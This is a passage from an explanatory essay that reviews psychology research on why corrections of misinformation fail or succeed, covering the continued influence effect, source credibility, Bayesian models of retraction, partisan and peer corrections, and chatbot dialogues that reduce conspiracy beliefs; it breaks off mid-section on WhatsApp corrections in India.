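# Why Corrections From AI Systems Can Succeed Where Human Corrections Fail

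## How corrections work and why they often fail

A correction is a message telling someone that a claim they have encountered or believe is false. The simplest kind, a retraction, only withdraws the claim, while debunking adds reasons and evidence against it. Psychologists have tested both for decades, and corrections work better than their reputation suggests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, concluded that debunking reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them, and only rarely makes people believe them more strongly.

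*You lose the person; they're still there but you don't recognize them* (2025) studied people whose partners believe conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful actors. Participants often began by laying out the facts and expecting their partners to accept them. The facts did not persuade their partners, confrontation often made the conflict worse, and some participants came to think they had been naive to try. Yet *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reported that a conversation with a chatbot lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect was still there two months later. An MIT Sloan press release, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), told readers that they had probably failed to persuade a moon-landing denier and that ChatGPT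 might have better luck.

The two studies are not directly comparable. The partners were living with beliefs that had already strained a relationship, the chatbot's users were adults recruited online, and neither study followed the same believer through both kinds of conversation. However, in a later experiment, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) asked participants beforehand whether they had heard many arguments against their belief and had discussed it with people who disagreed. Those who had done so changed their beliefs about as much as those who had not. So a person can remain unpersuaded by other people's objections and still revise a belief after a few messages from a chatbot.

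### The warehouse fire

Corrections also fail when people have no family, party or pride at stake. The best-known demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire, which the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan adapted from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. They published their full journal report in 1994 and described the main experiments in two conference papers.

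Participants read a booklet of short dispatches about a fire at a stationery wholesaler, one to a page, and may not turn back. A police investigator reports that cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders had been in a closet. Other dispatches mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. In a second message, the investigator reports that the closet had actually been empty. Participants then write down what they remember, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task, and answer a questionnaire. Ten questions cover facts from the story, and ten call for inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Two final questions check whether participants noticed any correction.

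The researchers ask inference questions without telling readers to use the information about the closet. A reader who answers "the paint cans" is still reasoning from the withdrawn claim, and the researchers count such answers.

In the first of the two papers, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave the story to 64 students. Readers who got the correction late in the booklet referred to the paint and gas 2.7 times on average, and those who got it on the next page did so 3.5 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers who had never read about the materials referred to them 1.0 times on average. Everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction, so forgetting does not explain why they kept referring to the materials. Psychologists call this tendency to keep reasoning from a corrected claim the continued influence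 effect.

Readers in the immediate group, who met the correction on the next page, had hardly any time to draw conclusions from the paint cans, but they relied on the claim just as much as readers who were corrected later. The effect therefore can't come only from early conclusions that readers failed to discard. At least some of the damage happens after the correction, when people go back to a claim they know to be false and use it.

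*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) gives evidence that a false claim lingers because it explains something, not merely because it is easy to remember. One group of students read that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most could recall this later, yet they made an average of only 1.13 inferences in which such materials fed the fire. Students who read that the materials were in the closet made 3.88 such inferences if they got no correction and 3.40 if they got one.

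Later studies typically find that corrections work a little better. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes the standard task, which compares readers who got a correction, readers who got none and readers who never saw the false claim. The corrected group usually relies on the claim less than the uncorrected group, but often more than the group that never saw it. Experimenters still find this effect with new stories, most recently in an eye-tracking study, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026).

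### Why the claim survives, and what displaces it

Two accounts of memory compete to explain this. According to the model-updating account, readers build a mental model, or situation model, of what happened, what caused it and who is to blame, and they never fully work the retraction into it. Without the paint cans, the explosions and toxic fumes would have no cause, so readers keep a complete model that is partly false rather than an accurate one with a gap. According to the rival account, the problem arises later, when readers answer questions. They have both the false claim and its correction in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically while the correction takes effort to recall, so they sometimes recall only the claim.

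*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the first account more directly than any earlier study. The researchers interrupted 435 readers of an invented news report, once after the false claim and once after the retraction, to ask open questions about what was happening. The more a reader's understanding of the event still included the claim after the retraction, the more that reader relied on it 45 minutes later (a correlation of 0.57). The researchers acknowledge that some of this correlation arises because both sets of questions concern the same event. In half of the groups, the reader's *original* understanding also predicted later answers over and above the updated one, as if the retraction had produced a second version and left the first accessible. The researchers think neither the model-updating account nor the retrieval account can explain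 this on its own. An earlier experiment, *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (2022), produced results that fitted the retrieval account better. The two accounts are compatible, and probably both processes occur.

The practical advice is much the same either way. If the false claim survives because it fills a gap, the corrector should fill the gap with something else. Johnson and Seifert tried this in their second 1993 experiment, with 81 students. Some learned only that the closet had been empty, while others also went on to read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums.

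| What the story said | Inferences from paint and gas | Inferences from arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Closet empty from the start, signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

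Denial alone had almost no effect, although 95% of the readers who received it could recall it. Readers who were given arson as an alternative explanation switched to it, and drew about as many arson inferences as people who had never heard of the paint. This result is easy to oversell, because the last column shows that these readers still mentioned the paint and gas, without noting that neither had been there, nearly as often as everyone else who had read about them.

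Connor Desai and Reimers told some readers that a false report had appeared because somebody lied or made a mistake. Neither explanation worked better than simply saying the report was false. That makes sense if readers are missing part of the story of the fire, because knowing that a reporter lied does not tell them what blew up. Restating the original claim while correcting it seems to help. In the eye-tracking study, an explicit reminder of the claim reduced its later influence and improved memory for the retraction, presumably because readers could see the two side by side.

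It is less certain how far these findings apply to beliefs people have held for years. The warehouse story was fictional, and its readers had known about the closet for only a few minutes. According to a 2024 review, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, debunking may work much less well on real-world misinformation than on invented stories. But the experiments do show that stubbornness and partisanship aren't the only reasons corrections fail, since the Michigan undergraduates had no reason to be attached to the belief that the closet held paint.

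### Source credibility

The police investigator who corrects himself in the warehouse story is a fairly neutral figure, but most people who make corrections are not, and listeners judge how believable they seem. This is called source credibility, and it has two parts. Expertise is the speaker's perceived ability to know the truth, and trustworthiness is the speaker's perceived willingness to tell it. A brother-in-law may be honest but know nothing about vaccines. A suspicious listener may distrust a drug company's chief scientist despite the scientist's expertise.

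Both parts are perceptions, so an experimenter can vary them without changing the message. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend that corrections come from trusted figures, including religious, political and community leaders, and laboratory retractions work better when they come from a more credible source. But many of these experiments vary both parts together. Hey and colleagues, for example, compared professional journalists with a record of accuracy to bloggers who had misled readers before, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two parts. The distinction matters for chatbots because a user might think a chatbot is well informed but doubt the company behind it, or think it is impartial but doubt its facts.

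### Measuring a change of belief

The chatbot experiments measure how much a participant's belief in a conspiracy theory changes. The participant describes the theory in their own words and explains what makes it convincing, and an AI model condenses the answer into a single statement, called the focal belief. The participant rates this statement from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true), talks with the chatbot, and rates it again. The outcome is the difference between the two ratings.

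Percentages and points are easy to confuse. A 20% fall from a rating of 80 is 16 points, which leaves the person at 64, still leaning toward believing the claim.

A fall in belief also has to be compared with the change in a control group that goes through the same procedure without the treatment. These studies admit only people who rate their belief at 50 or above, and some of them happen to give an unusually high rating that day and would give a lower one the next time regardless of treatment. This is called regression to the mean. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, control participants chatted with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs, and their belief fell by 1.4 points. Belief fell by 14.6 points among participants whose conspiracy theory the AI argued against, so the treatment accounts for roughly 13 points of that fall.

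To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide such a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread. The result is a standardized effect size, usually written *d*. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Costello and colleagues divided the gap between their two groups by the standard deviation of the ratings before treatment, which was about 15 points, and got 0.88.

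The choice of divisor can make the same change in belief look considerably larger or smaller. In their first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation of the ratings rose from 15.6 before the conversation to 24.6 after it, because everyone started in the upper half of the scale and only some people moved. Dividing the fall by the average of the two standard deviations gives the published effect size of 0.54, while dividing by the first alone would have given 0.70.

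The warehouse studies used inference questions, which measure what people use in their reasoning, while ratings taken after a chat record what people say they believe. The two can differ. Across the groups in Johnson and Seifert's first 1993 experiment, only 13% of students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly on the free-recall test what was responsible for the fire, though 64.5% mentioned them somewhere in their answers. A lower rating after a chat is therefore good evidence that someone's opinion has changed, but weaker evidence that they have stopped using the old claim in their reasoning.

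### Three explanations for the chatbots' results

Why might a machine succeed where a spouse fails? Costello and colleagues group the candidates under content, source and interaction.

The content explanation is that the AI has better arguments. People who believe in a particular plot have specific reasons, often obscure ones, that few relatives can answer on the spot. A chatbot can draw on a huge range of subjects and respond to the exact document or photograph that the believer finds convincing. It can also say what happened instead, which is what the warehouse readers needed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), which describes another debunking chatbot, cites the same finding about explanatory gaps. If the content explanation is right, removing the evidence should ruin the effect, and a person with the same evidence should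 do about as well as the AI.

People may instead defer to the AI because they see it as objective, accurate and politically neutral. Participants in the 2024 experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and the instructions presented it as neutral. If this explanation is right, the same words should be more persuasive when labeled as coming from an AI than from a human. Earlier research does not settle whether an AI label should make a message more or less persuasive, since people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's and sometimes judge an algorithm more harshly for its mistakes.

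According to the interaction explanation, chatbots can succeed because of how the exchange goes. A chatbot does not show impatience, bring up old grievances or try to win. It answers each objection at length, and a believer can back down in front of it without losing face. If this explanation is right, one well-targeted message should work much less well than a conversation, and turning the conversation into a contest should make it less effective. The interaction and content explanations overlap, however, because fitting the evidence to one person's reasons belongs to both.

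All three could be true to some degree, and separating them takes experiments that change one factor at a time. This is harder with a chatbot than with a printed retraction because of how the large language model behind the chatbot works. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns extracted from an enormous body of writing. Each prediction depends on the whole conversation so far, so the same question can get one answer in a new conversation and a different one after hours of talk about a shared theory.

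## Laboratory retractions: trustworthiness counts for more than expertise

Before anyone compared chatbots with people, psychologists had tested whether the same retraction works better from some speakers than from others. In a 2010 study, Guillory and Geraci asked readers why they thought someone had issued a retraction. Most said that it corrected an honest mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up, and the suspicious readers were more likely to keep using the original claim. Guillory and Geraci's follow-up, *Correcting erroneous inferences in memory* (2013), had participants read that a witness had seen a politician accept a bribe, and then read a retraction from a source of high or low credibility. In the first experiment, readers mentioned the bribe less often when the retraction came from the credible source. Of the two later experiments, one varied the source's expertise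 while keeping trustworthiness at a moderate level, and the other varied trustworthiness while keeping expertise at a moderate level. Only trustworthiness changed how well the retraction worked.

The choice of experts makes this result hard to interpret. Two of the three high-expertise sources were the accused politician and his campaign manager, while the low-expertise sources included the wife of his political rival. The politician knows whether he took a bribe, but he would deny it either way. He also isn't an expert in the ordinary sense of having training and experience.

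### A cleaner test

Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, set out to repeat the test with better sources. They first asked 80 online raters to judge how expert and trustworthy various possible retractors would be for each of 14 short news stories. In one story, a water department shuts its intake after fish die in a river, and early reports blame pollution from a mining company. A man named Todd Hunter then explains that mining caused no contamination. Raters judged him in several roles, including Water Department biologist and mine employee.

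The researchers kept six stories and gave them to 53 volunteers from psychology courses at the University of Western Australia. Each student read one story with no retraction, four with retractors who were high or low in trustworthiness and in expertise, and one with the best retractor available. The students then answered inference questions, such as whether the mining company should pay a fine, and the researchers scored their reliance on the original claim from 0 to 10. The students also rated the sources, and their ratings largely matched those of the first group.

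| Source of the retraction | Rated expertise (0–4) | Rated trustworthiness (0–4) | Reliance on the claim (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraction | – | – | 5.31 |
| Low expertise, low trustworthiness | 1.62 | 1.32 | 5.04 |
| High expertise, low trustworthiness | 2.64 | 1.20 | 5.19 |
| Low expertise, high trustworthiness | 1.53 | 1.92 | 4.37 |
| High expertise, high trustworthiness | 2.69 | 2.35 | 4.33 |
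| Highest available on both | 3.47 | 3.02 | 4.55 |

Retractions from distrusted sources had no detectable effect, even when the source was an expert. Trusted sources lowered the score by about a point, whether or not they knew much about the subject. These results suggest that a trusted amateur can correct people more effectively than a distrusted specialist, which is one reason to expect corrections from friends to work. But a trusted amateur can also be wrong. Ecker and Antonio mention a newspaper that set the views of a regular swimmer at Bondi Beach against the scientific consensus on rising sea levels.

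One point out of ten is a small effect. Retractions in comparable experiments have roughly halved reliance on the false claim. Each retraction here was a single sentence with no evidence or alternative explanation, and across all conditions the students believed the original claim more than its retraction.

The experiment did not show that retractions from distrusted sources failed because readers disbelieved them. The more strongly students believed a retraction, the less they relied on the retracted claim, but their belief ratings did not differ reliably between trusted and distrusted sources.

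The second experiment did not replicate the main result. Sixty-eight new students read four of the stories, and this time all the retractors were experts, some trusted and some not. Students who never saw the false claim scored 3.13, a baseline the first experiment lacked. Those who saw it without a retraction scored 4.93, compared with 5.24 for those who got a retraction from a trusted source and 5.88 for those who got one from a distrusted source. Neither retraction helped, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Even the 23 students who gave the trusted source's retraction the highest possible credibility rating averaged 4.83, far above the baseline.

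In the second experiment, students had to rate the credibility of every message as they read it. Ecker and Antonio suspect this may have made the students suspicious of everything, especially retractions. They call this explanation speculative, and it doesn't fit neatly with other work in which judging a claim before its correction made the correction *more* effective.

Results elsewhere are mixed too. Pluviano, Della Sala and Watt (2020), in *The effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on recollection*, also found that a source's trustworthiness helped correct belief in false claims about vaccines, while expertise did not. Their participants became no more willing to vaccinate, however. *Vaccination against misinformation*, which tested a psychological technique rather than a medical vaccine, found trustworthy retractors no more effective than expert ones. It suggests that participants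 may not have paid attention to the source at all. Earlier research supports this explanation, since van Boekel and colleagues (2017) found that credibility affected how people processed a refutation only when the instructions told them to attend to it.

Two other research teams found that refutations from health agencies, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, worked better than refutations from an individual. In one of these studies, refutations from the news agency Reuters worked as well as those from the health agency, so the advantage may come from being an organization rather than from expertise.

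### When expertise does count

Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, thought earlier researchers had dismissed expertise too quickly. Many of the experts in those experiments stood to gain if people believed the retraction. A reader who notices this starts to wonder whether the expert is lying, and then has little reason to care how much the expert knows.

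They used the warehouse fire story again, this time with a named investigator, John Anderson, who says there is no evidence that paint and gas had been stored there. Some readers learned that Anderson had investigated hundreds of fires over 20 years, and others that this was his first. Half of the readers also learned that he owned a lot of stock in the company, and that the stock would lose value if paint and gas had been stored there.

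In the first study, with 226 participants, Anderson's experience made the retraction more believable and lowered belief in the claim, but only if he owned no stock. His experience also made him seem more honest, so the researchers had to control for perceived honesty statistically. In a second study, with 353 students, they varied his honesty directly, describing him either as someone who tells the truth at personal cost or as someone rumored to lie when it suits him.

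Without the stock, expertise and honesty each lowered agreement with the false claim by roughly 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, but neither made a significant difference with it. On the open questions, expertise made no difference to how often readers used the paint and gas in their explanations, while an honest investigator reduced such answers by about half an answer per reader, from an average of around four.

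The advantage of trustworthiness is therefore clearest in what people go on to infer. When researchers ask people directly what they believe, as the chatbot experiments do, a disinterested expert can be as effective as an honest person. Susmann and Wegener also found that even with an expert who had nothing to gain, average agreement with the false claim stayed near or above the middle of the scale.

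### When it is reasonable to keep believing

The continued influence effect, which has so far looked like a mistake, can be reasonable. If a careful reporter makes a claim and a notorious liar denies it, a sensible reader will go on believing the reporter. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argued in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that psychologists had overlooked this, and that a retraction is better understood as one of two conflicting testimonies.

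Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much belief should remain. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Let *a* be the chance that the original source speaks truly on a matter like this, and *r* the same chance for the retractor. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × *a*/(1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*

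The first fraction is how much the original report raises the odds, and the second is how much the retraction lowers them. Suppose a reader starts with no view, so the prior odds are 1, and the original source is right 80% of the time. The report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which brings belief to 80%. How much the retraction then changes that belief depends on the retractor.

| Retractor's reliability (*r*) | Retraction multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Final belief |
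|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.50 | 6.00 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 31% |

A retractor who is right 60% of the time leaves belief at 73%, and a reader can rationally stay there. One who is right 90% of the time lowers it to 31%. At 50%, the retraction provides no evidence either way, and below 50%, a denial is evidence for the claim, as it would be for someone who suspects a cover-up.

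The arithmetic gives no reason to weigh honesty above knowledge. A denial from an honest speaker who knows nothing is a guess, and an accused politician would issue the same denial whether guilty or innocent, so neither denial should change anyone's mind. It is therefore rather strange that Ecker and Antonio found no effect of expertise in their first experiment. They suggest that readers may have learned to discount signs of expertise, since self-declared experts often know less than they claim, and that people who doubt a retraction tend to worry about deceit before error.

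*Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) tested the rational account by varying the credibility of both sources in two experiments, with 151 and 146 participants. When the original source was more credible than the retractor, readers relied on the claim more than a control group that had never seen it, with effect sizes above 0.82. The effect disappeared when the retractor was more credible, and both results fit the rational account.

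When a claim and its retraction come from equally credible sources, they should cancel out and leave belief where it began, as in the row for 0.8. In the second experiment, however, readers still relied on the claim more than the control group did, with effect sizes above 0.51. Some of the continued influence effect is therefore reasonable caution about a doubtful retractor, and some is the kind of memory error that the warehouse experiments had suggested.

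Timing also matters. In their 2026 experiment, Hey and colleagues told half the readers about each source's record just before its statement, and the other half only after they had read the statement and answered questions about it. Readers who knew beforehand gave both records about the same weight. Readers who found out afterwards did not adjust at all, although they had the information well before the final test. At first they had treated the unknown original source much as other readers treated a journalist with a good record. A reader following the formula would have revised the estimate no matter when the information arrived.

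### What changes when a source withdraws its own claim

The formula multiplies the two fractions, which is valid only if the sources are independent. This means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning what the first source said doesn't change the probability of what the second will say. Two strangers who inspect the same closet on different days are nearly independent. Two reporters at the same network may not be, because the second has read the first's story and may share an editor or informants with the first.

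A source that withdraws its own claim breaks the assumption completely, and the effect can be much larger than that of an outside denial. Suppose a newspaper accuses a factory of dumping chemicals, and readers put the paper's reliability at 80%. If a second paper with a reliability of 60% denies the story, belief falls only to 73%, because the first report still counts as evidence. If the first paper instead announces that it confused two companies with similar names, readers learn that it would have printed the accusation whether or not this factory had dumped anything. The report is therefore no longer evidence either way, so its fraction drops from 4 to 1 and belief returns to its original 50%. An outside denial would need a reliability of 80% to have the same effect.

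The newspaper doesn't have to know anything about chemicals to do this, because readers only have to believe its account of its own mistake. Even partial belief can undo much of the story's effect. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that lawyers forced the newspaper to withdraw a sound story should end at 0.7 × 50% plus 0.3 × 80%, or 59%. But withdrawal alone can't take belief below its starting point. To do that, the newspaper would have to supply evidence that the factory is innocent, just as an outsider would.

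Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, reached a less favorable conclusion with a fuller model. They asked 101 participants how reliable various sources were and how likely each was to make a false statement, then fed the answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. In one story, a police officer reports the cause of a car accident. When the officer contradicted himself, the modelled belief about the cause did not return to its original level, and his estimated reliability fell instead. A speaker who reverses himself has shown that he makes mistakes, and the reversal might be one of them. The newspaper avoids this problem only because it can explain what went wrong.

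Real readers may not draw that distinction. Connor Desai and Reimers found no benefit from explaining that a false report came from a lie or an error, although according to the calculation it should help. The investigator in the original warehouse story also corrected himself, with little effect.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found wider support for self-correction. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fit the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the falsehood. They worked less well after a delay, after repeated exposure to the false claim, or when the claim had come from a credible source. Oddly, the retractor's credibility had no significant effect, possibly because early experiments mostly used fairly credible retractors,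 which left little variation to detect.

The result on self-correction should be interpreted cautiously because it comes from comparing studies that also differed in their stories, measures and participants. Madsen and colleagues made the comparison within a single experiment. They assigned some readers to a retraction from the original source and others to a retraction from someone else. Both groups believed the claim less than readers who got no retraction, and the researchers attributed the effect to that drop rather than to a difference between the two retraction groups. But with about 34 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest advantage for either source.

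Their participants trusted the source less after a contradiction, much as the network implied they should, whether the source had contradicted itself or someone else had contradicted it. They also lowered their belief in the claim by more than the network implied. The loss of trust is a problem for a speaker with more to say, such as a chatbot retracting its earlier answers, because the admission that weakens the old claim can also weaken whatever the speaker says next.

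## Corrections from friends, family and fellow partisans

The retractors in those laboratory stories were strangers whom readers knew only from a line or two of description. In ordinary life, the person who objects to a rumor is often what researchers call an in-group messenger, someone who shares a valued identity with the believer, such as party, religion, family or friendship. If trustworthiness matters as much as the laboratory work suggests, in-group messengers should do better than strangers and perhaps experts.

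People may believe a partisan's correction for two different reasons. A Republican may trust another Republican because they belong to the same party. But a Republican who defends a Democratic president's law gains nothing by it and may lose friends, which gives listeners of any party a reason to think the statement is sincere. When a Republican senator tells Republican voters that a rumor about the law is false, both reasons apply, so an experiment that used only this pairing could not separate their effects.

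### Republicans and the "death panels"

In the summer of 2009, a rumor spread that President Obama's health care reform would require elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote that her parents and her baby would have to stand before Obama's "death panel". The plan actually included money for doctors to counsel patients about end-of-life care. In July 2010, four months after the reform became law, 33% of Americans in a YouGov poll still believed in the death panels and another 22% were unsure.

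Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested who could best rebut the rumor. In May 2010 he randomly assigned 1,701 American adults to read one of four news stories or none. The first story contained only the rumor, in quotations from opponents of the law. The second also explained what the law really provided, with supporting quotes from the American Medical Association and the AARP, which represents retired people. The other two repeated all of this and ended with a politician calling the rumor false, Republican senator John Isakson in one and Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer in the other.

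Participants then said whether the law required elderly patients to meet officials about options "including euthanasia". Berinsky counted only those who rejected the claim outright, because he thought even a "not sure" helps a rumor spread. He also reported separate results for the about 55% who had passed two attention checks, and he questioned many of these people again about a week later.

| Story | Rejected the rumor, all participants | Rejected it, careful readers | Careful readers questioned twice: at first | The same people a week later |
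|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Rumor only | 45% | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Rumor and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 58% | 51% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% | 68% | 58% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 61% | 53% |

Among careful readers, the Republican's rebuttal did best, nine points ahead of both the non-partisan correction (p = 0.068) and the Democrat's rebuttal (p = 0.147). Neither gap was statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the first came close. Among all participants, the three corrections did about equally well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correcting the rumor works better than printing it alone, but weaker evidence for the better-known conclusion that a Republican was the best person to correct it.

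Careful and careless readers may have differed because the senator's party appeared in one quotation at the end of a news story, where a hurried reader could miss it. But someone who gets a message from a sister or an old friend knows who sent it before reading it.

### Shared identity or sacrifice

Berinsky's Democratic participants help separate the two reasons for trust. They should have responded more to Blumenauer if shared identity mattered more, and more to Isakson, who was contradicting his own party, if sacrifice did. Among the careful readers, Isakson's rebuttal was the most effective for both Democrats and Republicans. This favors the sacrifice explanation but doesn't settle the question, because the groups were small once Berinsky had divided them by party, and most of the differences within them were not statistically significant.

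A 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, which Berinsky draws on, gives good reason to expect this result. In the model, a biased adviser is especially informative when the advice goes against the bias. Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion, because a denial is evidence against a rumor only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to issue it if the rumor were true. The earlier formula used one number for a source's reliability, but a partisan source needs two, because a partisan's willingness to deny something depends on whom the denial helps.

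Suppose, using invented percentages, that a Democratic politician would deny the death panel rumor 90% of the time if it were false and 60% of the time if it were true. A reader who thought the rumor was 50% likely to be true should lower that to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40%, after hearing the denial. Few Republican politicians would defend the law in either case, so suppose one would deny the rumor 30% of the time if it were false and 5% of the time if it were true. The Republican's denial should lower the same reader's estimate from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.3), or about 14%. The calculation doesn't use the reader's own party, so a Democrat and a Republican who agree about how politicians behave should both find the Republican more convincing.

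Isakson was an imperfect example of sacrifice because he, like Blumenauer, had helped draft the end-of-life provisions. He knew what they said and had his own work to defend. The two men's quotes also differed in wording, though participants in a later check judged the quotes equally strong.

The effect didn't last either. A week later, 58% of those who had read the Republican's rebuttal rejected the rumor, compared with 57% of those who had never read a story. In a second experiment that autumn, with 1,000 participants, 60% rejected the rumor after reading it with Isakson's rebuttal, compared with 48% after reading the rumor alone. By the following month the gap had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Berinsky suspects that repeating a rumor to correct it makes it more familiar, and that people mistake familiarity for truth once they have forgotten the details.

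Corrections against interest are also scarce. Berinsky examined the 52 evening news stories on five American networks that mentioned death panels between 2009 and 2012. Only about 10% included a rebuttal from a Republican. Such rebuttals are credible because they go against the speaker's political interests, but most politicians avoid making them for the same reason.

Religion offers a test of group identity outside American party politics. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, showed 1,600 Indian adults WhatsApp conversations in which someone posted a falsehood about COVID-19. In some versions another user replied with an ordinary correction. In others the reply quoted Hindu scripture on the importance of truth. In some of the versions with scripture, the researchers also made the chat look like a Hindu religious group, to suggest that fellow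 Hindus disapproved of the falsehood.

The results depended on the kind of falsehood. For conspiracy theories about the pandemic, every religious version of the correction reduced belief compared with an unrelated conversation, and adding a religious message made a correction more effective than the ordinary one. For medical falsehoods, which often drew on traditional remedies, the religious message had no effect unless the correction also came from a religious group. Shared identity seems to have helped with these older, more deeply rooted beliefs, but the correction still did no better than an ordinary one.

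Even this experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of shared identity. Some of the falsehoods circulating at the time blamed Muslims for the virus or promoted cures associated with Hindu practice. A Hindu who rejects such a story shares the reader's identity but also gives up a claim that flatters the group, which the reader may take as a sign of sincerity.

### Friends and strangers on Twitter

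A friend's correction also draws on the relationship. Drew Margolin, Anikó Hannák and Ingmar Weber studied Twitter exchanges in which one user answered another's false claim with a fact-check. Their paper appeared in print in 2018, and Poynter (2017), the journalism institute's news site, interviewed Margolin when it first came out. The researchers found 229 cases in which the corrected person's reply showed whether they accepted the correction. When the two users followed each other, 73% accepted it, compared with 39% when neither followed the other.

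Margolin's explanation, in Newswise's *Twitter followers use friendships to fight fake news*, was that "people don't want to look foolish in front of their friends" and care less what strangers think. This concerns what the believer stands to lose by clinging to an error in front of a friend, and has little to do with whether the friend seems honest or well informed. Still, users accepted corrections of political rumors less often than those of other rumors.

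The 34-point gap is large, but the data are observational, and friends differ from strangers in many ways besides friendship. They may phrase things more kindly, correct different sorts of claims, or speak up mainly when they expect a good reception. The figures also leave out people who didn't reply, and friends got replies more often than strangers did (44% against 24%). If silence meant rejection, only about 32% of friends' corrections and 9% of strangers' would have succeeded, a gap of 23 points. But a person might delete a post or change their mind without replying, and people who told a friend "you're right" may just have wanted to end an awkward exchange. Margolin told Poynter that the study captured people who were willing to *state* they were wrong.

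In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a social connection itself changes how people respond to a correction. They ran twelve Twitter accounts that appeared to belong to American men, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The accounts replied to people who had shared political articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false, and politely linked to the fact-check. For a randomly chosen half of these people, the account had followed them the day before and liked three of their posts. The researchers tried to send 1,586 corrections, and 1,456 got through.

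When the corrector belonged to the user's own party, this slight acquaintance raised by 6.6 percentage points the chance of a response, such as a reply, like, share or deletion of the false post. Negative responses, in which the user resisted the correction, rose by 5.2 points, while positive ones rose by 1.4, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, so the experiment cannot show whether a connection mostly draws out disagreement. A higher response rate also does not necessarily mean that more users were persuaded.

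Among accounts that had not first become acquainted with the user, sharing the user's party changed the response rate by only 0.3 points. Users had noticed the accounts' politics, since they were more likely to follow back accounts from their own party. About 18% of the corrections from friendly accounts of the opposite party never arrived, probably because many users had blocked the account, so the results for that group are hard to interpret.

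The follow-up surveys in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* suggest why acquaintance produced replies. Participants imagined a reply from a user who had, or had not, followed them and liked their posts. They felt more obliged to answer the acquaintance, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the message contained a correction. The obligation is ordinary politeness toward someone who has shown an interest. A follow and three likes are much less than friendship, and a real friend may get attention and trust that a stranger's account can't.

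Friends may also help a correction spread. Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues found in *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* that people passed on debunking messages more often when they came from someone close or someone who generally shared their politics. Voice recordings corrected beliefs better than text or images did. The finding about close ties concerns sharing, though, and a person can forward a message without changing their own mind.

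### Peers in Indian group chats

On an encrypted service such as WhatsApp, the platform can't attach warning labels to false messages, so corrections have to come from other members of the chat. *'I Don't Think That's True, Bro!' Social corrections of misinformation in India* (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2023) tested such corrections with about 5,100 participants. *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?* (Chowdhury, 2020) describes an early version of the study, in which Hindi speakers saw nine WhatsApp threads. In some threads, another user disputed a false claim. Some of these corrections cited a credible fact-checker, while others gave no evidence.

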